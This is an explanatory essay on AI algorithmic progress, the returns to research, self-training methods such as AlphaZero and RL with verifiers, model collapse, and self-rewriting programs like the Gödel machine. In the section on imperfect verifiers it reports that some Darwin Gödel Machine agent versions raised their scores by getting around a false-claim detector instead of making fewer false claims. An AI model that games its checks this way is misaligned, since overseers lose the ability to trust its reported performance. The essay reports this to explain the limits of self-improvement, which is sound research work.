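Scale dependence makes a yearly rate of algorithmic progress hard to define. Suppose a developer trains the same improved transformer every year with increasing compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold. The developer could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress or none, depending on the comparison, without having invented anything since the first year.

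If compute stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop as well, and the transformer's lead over the LSTM would stay the same until someone found a new method. New methods might also be harder to recognise, because an idea that only works at large scale can look useless in a small test. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale.

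DeepSeek-V3 is some evidence that progress can continue with limited compute. Its developer had restricted access to advanced chips, and the final training run took just 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. But this figure leaves out the earlier experiments, which usually take more compute than the final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and they cite similar proportions for Chinese companies.

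### Better data

Scale-dependent changes can't easily explain why models kept improving during periods when training compute hardly grew. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Early language models learned from raw web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite this text, choose the mixture of subjects, and add synthetic data (text written by other models) aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Epoch AI, which reviews Millidge's case, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and that the data company Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion.

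Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability and took 3 percent of the compute used to train the larger model. This gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, without which the small one could not have existed. Distillation of this kind also doesn't by itself show how to build a model better than the larger one. It therefore explains fast catching up much better than it explains progress at the frontier.

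Other evidence suggests that data can't explain all of the progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. In a large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the best new dataset gave a tenfold gain. Epoch AI concludes that data and scale-dependent changes both matter, but that it isn't clear whether the estimates for either one account for the observed progress.

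The distinction matters for self-improvement because an AI system that needs ever larger training runs to benefit from its ideas has to wait for more chips. If the gains come from data instead, the system may be able to make progress by writing better examples and practice problems, provided it can tell which ones are good.

### What Anthropic's figures add

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Figures Anthropic released in December 2026 show that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high.

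According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the limit of 10^26 includes post-training. A reply points out that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

The ECI gives a rough idea of how much efficiency must have improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 and Claude Fable 5.2, released about 29 months later, has 174. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 44 points takes about 860 times as much effective compute. The share that came from better methods depends on how much training compute grew:

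- With no growth in compute, efficiency rose about 16-fold a year.
- With tenfold growth, it rose about sixfold a year.
- With hundredfold growth, it rose about 2.4-fold a year.

If outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's training compute, they have underestimated its algorithmic progress. This is a reason to prefer the higher estimates of recent algorithmic progress, though the evidence comes from one company, which considers itself more efficient than its competitors.

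Kaplan also published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, and the figures show how much a study of pretraining alone can miss. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports them alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Developer's measure of pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
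| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. At the usual rate, a gain that size would take about 30 times as much training compute. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 took extra compute for reinforcement learning and reasoning, but someone tracking only pretraining would have seen almost no progress.

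Progress can require a lot of compute even when the final training run is modest. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

### A few deep insights or many small ones

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. They disagreed partly about where intelligence comes from. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work could produce most of the improvement, so a project that found them might advance extremely fast. Hanson thought capable systems need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many modest improvements, which different groups find and borrow from one another.

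A single change of architecture produced 72 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues account for, which seems to support Yudkowsky. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that relies heavily on their work, also singles out the transformer, along with the Chinchilla correction. But that correction was a better ratio of training text to model weights, which is hardly a deep insight into minds.

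*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to that essay, argues for many smaller gains and lists more than half a dozen changes in the recipe of one recent open model. One of them, a new rule for updating weights called Muon, gives about a twofold gain by itself. The reply also compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and finds a gain of more than tenfold without distillation or synthetic data. Ten independent improvements of 1.3-fold each would produce a similar gain, since 1.3^10 is about 14. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements overlap when combined, so the real total would probably be smaller.

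Hanson's view held up better on whether one project would pull ahead. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors were soon using it. The benefits arrived over several years, as training runs grew large enough to make the most of the design. Reasoning models followed a similar course. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute. If Millidge is right about data, much of the progress since then has come from the kind of accumulated content that Hanson emphasised.

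A few large ideas seem to have mattered more than most others, but none gave its inventor a lasting lead. However, human researchers were publishing many of their best ideas at the time, and a company that keeps its methods secret could hold on to an advantage for longer. If progress depends on rare changes of architecture, a smooth past trend is also a poor guide to when the next change will come.

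### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Discoveries can come quickly even when each one takes a lot of work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. It found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity (the growth rate divided by the number of researchers) has halved about every 13 years.

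By the same measure, AI research is getting harder much faster than chip research did. If a laboratory's research input triples every year while algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, its research productivity falls by two-thirds each year.

This seems to support Thorstad, whose argument against an intelligence explosion rests partly on the claim that good ideas become harder to find. But the chip figures can also be read as showing that extra research effort brought large gains even as ideas became harder to find. Over about four decades, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled some 20 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of chip density.

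Chip research still didn't lead to runaway progress, because denser chips could do only a small part of the work of designing the next ones. Thorstad's critics expect AI to be different because, if AI systems do the research, more efficient algorithms mean more or better researchers on the same computers. The amount of research could then grow as fast as the difficulty of finding new ideas. Thorstad could still be right that ideas get harder to find, but whether AI progress would run away also depends on how much progress extra research brings.

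Thorstad gives other reasons to expect growth to slow, including bottlenecks and physical limits. If AI did 90 percent of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would still go only ten times as fast. Software has limits too. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already runs at 50 percent of the efficiency its hardware allows, so its efficiency can at most double. But they point out that other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go, so we can infer little about the limit on a whole system from the limit on one part.

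Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear growth in performance, for example in chess. That argument is weaker, because the shape of the growth depends on the scale used to measure performance, as the chess ratings showed.

### Estimating the returns to AI research

The figure missing from this dispute is the returns to research, the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency gained per doubling of cumulative research input. Economists usually call it *r*. In the simplest models of fully automated research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. When both quantities grow steadily, the calculation is short:

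r = log(yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency) / log(yearly growth in research input)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Other plausible figures give quite different answers:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | *r* if research input doubles each year | *r* if it triples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.1 | 0.7 |
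| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied more careful statistical methods to several kinds of software and to the wider economy. Their central estimate of *r* was somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. Epoch AI's review describes the estimates for AI software as very uncertain, with some below 1 and some above. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that existing estimates rely on the threefold figure for efficiency, which is probably too low. Using tenfold instead doubles the estimate of *r*.

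Research input is at least as hard to measure. It combines staff, compute for experiments, and the compute that runs AI systems doing research. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. If a company spent half its research budget on staff whose number doubles each year and half on experiment compute that grows 3.3-fold each year, its total input would grow about 2.6-fold a year (the square root of 2 × 3.3). But companies don't publish these shares, the known staff figures cover all employees rather than just researchers, and AI's contribution is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If input is growing faster than is usually estimated, *r* is lower.

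The threefold figure for efficiency covers 2012 to 2023, but the estimates of staff growth begin in 2022, so the years don't match either. A company also benefits from ideas that other companies and universities paid for, so its own spending doesn't cover all the research behind its progress.

Scale-dependent algorithms create a more basic problem. Developers obtained the transformer's large efficiency gain by increasing training compute after its invention, so a calculation that credits the whole gain to research overestimates *r*. This matters because arguments for a software-driven explosion assume roughly constant compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their new methods with those of a few months or a year earlier. Both sets use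 transformers, so the comparison excludes the transformer's growing lead over LSTMs.

Davidson illustrates the remaining error with invented numbers:

1. A company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026.
2. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient.
3. The company then tries the 2026 methods with only 10^25 calculations.
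4. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, so at constant compute the gain is only 2.5-fold.

If research input tripled over the year, *r* would be 1.1 by the first comparison and 0.8 by the second, so the choice of comparison determines whether *r* is above or below 1. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, a correction of this size would still leave *r* well above 1. Davidson's argument that the effect is small therefore needs real measurements, which Davidson asks companies to publish.

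Even an exact measurement of *r* would describe a period when researchers, experiment compute and training compute all grew together, and past data can't easily show which of them produced the gains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, and under that assumption software alone can't produce an explosion. Models that attribute most of the progress to researchers can fit the same data and allow an explosion. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can replace experiment compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute,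 or both.

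## How a model can learn from its own output

Developers already train models partly on text that other models wrote, and a model can also improve by training on its own answers. The second is surprising, because a model seems unable to teach itself anything it doesn't already know.

### The objection from information theory

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, relate the puzzle to a basic result called the data-processing inequality. Let W be some facts about the world, X a body of text about them, and Y anything computed from X without looking at the world again. Then:

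information in Y about W ≤ information in X about W

A model's answers can't contain more information about the world than the model and its training text already did, just as a computer program can't recover a number plate that the camera never captured.

The inequality is correct, but it ignores the computation needed to extract information. The number 8,633 has only one pair of prime factors, 89 and 97, so in this theory anyone who has the number already has the factors, even though finding them takes work. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point about AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. The short rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a computer with unlimited computing power would have nothing to learn from playing. AlphaZero's computing power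 was limited, and playing left it with megabytes of useful chess knowledge in its weights.

Computation doesn't always produce something worth learning, though. Finzi and colleagues took three simple rules for updating a row of cells, applied each 48 times, and trained language models to predict the results. The three programs were almost identical and took the same compute to run. The models quickly mastered the first rule. They made no progress on the second, whose results looked random, and kept improving on the third as they used more compute.

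Self-training can also bring in new information if something outside the model checks its answers. A verdict of right or wrong carries one bit if both are equally likely, and less otherwise. If a model is right one time in 1,000, the average verdict carries about 0.01 bits, because nearly every verdict is "wrong". Checks therefore provide the most information on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

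### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each move, and an estimate of the game's result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns:

1. **Play.** The program plays against itself, starting with a random network.
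2. **Search.** Before each move, it explores many possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. How often the search tried each move gives a new set of probabilities.
3. **Train.** When the game ends, the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and its estimates towards the actual result.
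4. **Repeat.** The updated network plays the next games.

For each position, training lowers this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result and v is the network's estimate of it. The network's move probabilities are p, and the search's are π. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives move A 60 percent and move B 40 percent. The search finds that A loses a piece several moves later, and ends with 20 percent for A and 80 for B. Training shifts the network's percentages towards 20 and 80. The next time a similar position comes up, the network favours B before the search begins, so the search can focus on later moves. The network learns from the search's result, which is better than its own first guess, and each improvement to the network also improves the search.

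AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to play games against itself and 64 to train the network. The fully trained version then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it had learned which moves were worth examining.

### Training on answers that pass a check

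A language model can follow a similar loop. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, traces it back to a 2022 method called STaR:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a set.
2. A program compares the answers with the correct ones.
3. The program discards the attempts with wrong answers.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce reasoning like the attempts that remain.

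Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers works on the same principle, but it also makes the model less likely to use approaches that failed. Generating many answers and checking them serves the same purpose as search in AlphaZero, because the answers that pass are better on average than the model's usual ones.

STaR still depends on people for its problems and answers. In Absolute Zero, a later method, one model sets and solves the problems, and a program that runs code checks that each problem is valid and each answer correct. R-Zero trains two copies of a model, one to set problems and one to solve them. The setter gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which is also when checking an answer gives the most information. A model with 4 billion weights gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests with R-Zero. But R-Zero had no outside answer key, and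 after a few rounds the quality of its answer labels fell, along with the model's scores.

A method called SEAL trains a model to write its own study material. The model reads a new passage, writes training examples based on it, and trains on them. It earns a reward if it then does better on test questions. After two rounds, its accuracy on questions about new passages rose from 32.7 to 47.0 percent. The method takes a lot of computation because testing each set of study material means training the model again. Learning new facts can also make the model forget old ones.

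### The gap between generating and verifying

If no outside check is available, a model can try to mark its own work. This is useful only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure that difference with what they call the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f, filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers, g is the verifier, and J is the average score of the answers. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. As a verifier, it accepts 80 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones:

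- It accepts 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones.
- Of the 50 accepted answers, 64 percent are right.
- The gap is 64 − 40 = 24 percentage points.

If training reproduces the filtered answers perfectly, the model's accuracy rises to 64 percent. This works only if the model's answers vary in quality, the verifier can distinguish better answers from worse ones, and training shifts the model toward the better ones.

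If the verifier were equally good in every round, accuracy would keep rising to 83 percent and then 93. But when Song and colleagues ran the loop on school mathematics problems, using models with between 7 and 72 billion weights, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank about as quickly for larger models as for smaller ones. Filtering removes the mistakes that the verifier can detect, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones it can't detect. The models also produced a narrower range of answers after each round, perhaps because they had rejected unusual correct answers.

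The gap also depends on the task. These are results for two models from the same family:

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion weights | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On trivia, a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. Only the largest models could check a completed sudoku reliably enough to benefit, even though checking one is easy in principle. Combining several kinds of check can help a little. On school mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter model's gap was between 2.1 and 2.5 points with any one of three checks, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

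These models are from 2024, and current ones are probably better at checking. The gap was also larger, relative to the room for improvement, in models with more pretraining compute. A better verifier would let a model get further before it stopped improving, but these experiments give no reason to think it would improve indefinitely.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues explain self-improvement without outside feedback as "sharpening". A model assigns some probability to every possible answer, and sharpening shifts that probability towards the answers in which the model is most confident.

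A model's most probable answer can be hard to find because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose a model starts an answer with token A 60 percent of the time and token B 40 percent. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a 20 percent chance. After B, one ending has a 90 percent chance, so that complete answer has a 36 percent chance. A program that always takes the most likely next token starts with A and misses the most likely answer. Huang and colleagues had models write 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. This often beat taking the most likely token at each step, and training on the chosen answers kept much of the benefit.

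Sharpening makes a model worse where its most likely answer is wrong. One version raises every probability to the fourth power and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent, this version makes it give the wrong one 84 percent of the time. Sharpening also helps little when the model almost never produces the good answer.

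### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

RL with an outside verifier might also only sharpen a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. At high k, pass@k therefore includes problems that a model solves only occasionally, whereas pass@1 is its ordinary accuracy.

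Yue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics and tested it on problems it hadn't seen:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's accuracy but reduced the range of problems it could solve. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, one model solved 23 before RL and 19 after, all of them among the original 23. Lucky guesses don't explain the difference, since Yue and colleagues checked the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard school problems it had answered correctly and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

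By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than the original model, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL does so much more in Go because a Go program has far fewer possible moves to explore and can learn from scratch. A language model has so many possible sentences to choose from that it can only explore close to what it already tends to write, because almost anything else is nonsense and earns no reward.

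Several later studies also found that RL mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model usually got right only after RL, and found that the original model could solve every one within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 RL-trained models with the models they came from. When the limit on output length was tight, most of the change in scores came from whether the models finished within it. When they had enough room to finish, the gain came mainly from being right more often on problems that the original could already solve. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points. All 20 models were trained from ones that could already reason, so Yang's result doesn't show what RL contributes at an earlier stage.

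Even so, RL does more than make a model's likeliest answers more common. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 contest problems on which RL had raised a model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Sharpening the original model with the fourth-power method gave it no consistent advantage. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the RL-trained model's likeliest next token wherever it differed from the original's. This changed only about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the original model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent. The substitutions also made the answers nearly twice as long, so a few early tokens can change the rest of an answer.

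In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show how much a model can gain just by choosing well between methods it already knows. They invented an arithmetic puzzle with two types of problem and taught a small model to solve them by working forwards, backwards or both. They then trained it with RL on longer problems. Models that knew one method levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent accuracy. Models that knew both reached at least 95 percent, because RL taught them which method suited which problem. None of the models invented a third method.

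The best evidence on the other side comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used programming puzzles in an invented language that could not have been in any model's training data. One model failed every puzzle of a certain type, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL didn't help, because it learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones, and every attempt had failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and after this warm-up went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then improved suddenly and eventually solved all the test puzzles.

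This is hard to describe as greater reliability alone. However, in other experiments, Sun and colleagues found that trained models did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution, though they could handle harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics, though its models often failed even on problems that combined skills.

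Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that RL adds more when a model has to use tools in sequence. They tested agents on questions that needed two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the original agent solved 77 and the RL-trained agent solved 81. But the RL-trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 22 percent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The RL-trained agent's lead is clearer over an agent trained to imitate expert solutions, which solved 73.

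Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. The chances of failure add up over a long task, so RL can take a model from almost never finishing one to usually finishing it just by making each step more reliable. Before RL, the model could already do each step but, in practice, not the whole task. For example, in *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights scored 69 percent on chains of three linked problems after practising on pairs, compared with 40 percent for one that had practised on single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that models reused parts of earlier solutions in arithmetic puzzles with more numbers and unfamiliar structures.

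So RL on final answers mostly makes existing skills more reliable, at least in the small public models that researchers can test. It can take a model further if partial credit or a series of easier problems leads towards the new skill. To improve itself in this way, a model needs someone or something to provide that credit or those problems. Greater reliability can still let a model complete long research tasks that it used to fail.

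### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own unchecked output can get worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when successive models train on more and more generated data.

When a model is trained on another model's output, rare things disappear first. If a model uses a certain phrase once in 1,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A new model trained only on a sample without the phrase may never produce it, and then later models won't either. The mathematics is clearest for a bell curve. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the curve's spread shrinks to zero if each new curve is fitted to samples from the last. With 100 samples each time and the usual formula, the expected variance falls by 1 percent per generation, so less than 1 percent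 of it is left after 500 generations.

This result assumes that each generation's data replaces the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when researchers kept the original human data and added generated data to it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) recommends using much less generated data than original data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* mentions a result in which collapse persists even when original and generated data are mixed. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. In some studies, error that stops growing counts as success even if the model is still worse than one trained on human data alone.

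A good verifier also helps prevent collapse, because it removes errors before the next model can learn them. But a verifier can't restore correct answers the model has stopped producing. Yue and colleagues' models became more accurate while solving a narrower range of problems, even though every reward came from a reliable check. Keeping old data and old versions of a model preserves some of that range.

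### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier with a small error rate can work well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. Suppose it accepts every right answer, but also accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones:

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

On the hardest problems, where a model has the most to learn, nearly all the answers it trains on would be wrong. Training also makes the mistakes that the verifier accepts more common, because they earn the same reward as right answers. The model stops improving at the real task once the verifier can no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones, but the model's score can keep rising.

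卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code. The goal was to reduce the agent's false claims, as measured by an automatic detector. Some versions improved their scores by getting around the detector instead of making fewer false claims. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart from the scores, so they had to look at what the agent had done. Hidden tests make this kind of failure easier to catch, because an agent can't adapt its work to a score it never sees.

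### Why mathematics and code came first

Self-training has worked best where answers can be checked quickly and accurately. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one in a fraction of a second, and a proof checker can check each line of a formal proof. Tests for code are less reliable, since a program can pass them all and still contain a bug, but they are fast. If a set of tests takes ten seconds, one computer can check 8,640 programs a day.

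Testing a research idea might take a week-long training run, and the result can still mislead, because a good idea can fail through a programming error and a poor one can succeed by luck. Small experiments are faster, but they are also an unreliable way to verify ideas, because some methods that do well at small scale fail at large scale. Judging whether a question was worth asking is harder still, and models are not yet good enough at this to replace human judges. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify the quality of feedback and independent testing as central limits on self-improvement.

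AI research has an advantage over most other sciences because its experiments run on computers and often produce a numerical result. A system could therefore practise some parts of the job, such as making training code faster, much as AlphaZero practised chess. For other parts, thinking longer is no substitute for running the experiment, which takes money and time. The rules of chess determine the answer to every question about the game, but a model's training text may not contain enough information to predict how a new training method will behave at full scale.

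## Programs that rewrite their own code

In AlphaZero and the other self-training methods, people wrote the procedure that turns a model's output into a better model, and that procedure did not change during training. A self-modifying program can change its own code. If it changes the code that searches for improvements, it might get better at improving itself. It might also break itself, or keep a change that only seems to help.

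### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Nobody has built a practical version, but it is the ideal that many later systems try to approximate. Its memory holds three things:

- **A problem solver**, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program.
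- **A set of axioms**, the statements from which proofs start. They describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, what is known about its environment, the cost of each operation, and a utility function that puts a number on expected future reward.
- **A proof searcher**, which looks for useful rewrites.

The search works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. Their instructions can only add an axiom, a valid inference or a direct reading of the machine's memory, so no false step can get in.
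2. These programs can also write a candidate replacement for any of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.
3. The searcher looks for a proof of one particular statement about the candidate:

   utility of switching now > utility of continuing with the present code

4. When it finds such a proof, the machine hands control to the candidate.

The machine is less short-sighted than a hill-climber because the right-hand side of the inequality, the value of continuing with the present code, includes the benefit of finding better rewrites later. Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. A candidate rewrite would raise this to 12 points an hour but delete the proof searcher, so the machine would earn 1,200 points in total. If the machine can expect to find a rewrite that earns 30 points an hour after ten more hours of searching, waiting would earn 10 × 10 + 90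 × 30 = 2,800. The machine therefore can't prove the inequality for the first candidate and keeps searching.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalizes this. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck in a local optimum.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem covers only the rewrites the machine makes, and the machine makes no rewrite unless it finds a proof. On machine B's dial, it could stay at setting 3 forever if its axioms didn't allow a proof that setting 8 was better. The result is also only as good as the axioms and the utility function, which people have to supply.

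### The cost of finding proofs

The initial proof searcher tries every possible proof-writing program and gives longer programs less time. With ten instructions to choose from, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10^20 of the total time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes roughly 10^23 steps, or a little over a day on a computer that does 10^18 steps a second. If the program is 30 instructions long instead, the search takes about 30 million years.

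Schmidhuber proves that this proof search is as fast as the best proof-writing program, up to a constant factor. That factor is 10^20 or 10^30. The machine could reduce it by rewriting its proof searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the original, slow one.

If a rewrite makes a subroutine twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that it is worth making without calculating the utility of making it or not. Most changes to a modern AI system are harder to justify. A new tool may help or confuse a coding agent, depending on how the model was trained, and no known set of axioms is enough to prove which will happen.

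Gödel also showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some real improvements even with unlimited time. Human developers can adopt improvements without a proof. They adopted the transformer because it did well in tests, without any proof that it would. Schmidhuber's reply that humans can't do much about an unproven improvement either is therefore plainly wrong in practice.

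### Löb's theorem and trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises when the new version will also make decisions by proof. Before handing over control, the machine would like to know that whatever its successor proves is true. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 limits this. For any formal system T that is strong enough for arithmetic:

if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P

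A short derivation uses another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T doesn't prove P, the enlarged system is consistent, because any contradiction in it would amount to a proof of P in T.
4. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent.
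5. T together with "P is false" therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves P.

Suppose a machine that reasons with T is considering a successor that also reasons with T and will take any action it proves safe. The machine can't foresee every action, so it needs a general guarantee that the actions its successor proves safe really are safe. By Löb's theorem, T can give that guarantee for a particular action only if T can already prove that action safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem at MIRI in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

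A machine can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker proof system. If the machine's axioms include the statement that a weaker system, T, is trustworthy, it can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only something weaker still, so a machine that starts 100 levels above the weakest system can have at most 100 generations of successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions in which the successors can continue indefinitely, though they considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

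Researchers have also tried replacing certainty with probability. Logical induction, a method that MIRI researchers published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to treat its own future estimates as reliable. It requires far too much computation to be practical, and it doesn't specify which rewrites a program should accept.

Many rewrites don't need a general guarantee. If a machine can prove that a new proof searcher will produce the same proofs as the old one in half the time, it doesn't have to prove that their conclusions are true. This approach works for gains in speed but not for a successor that reasons in a new way, and a large increase in intelligence would probably require new ways of reasoning.

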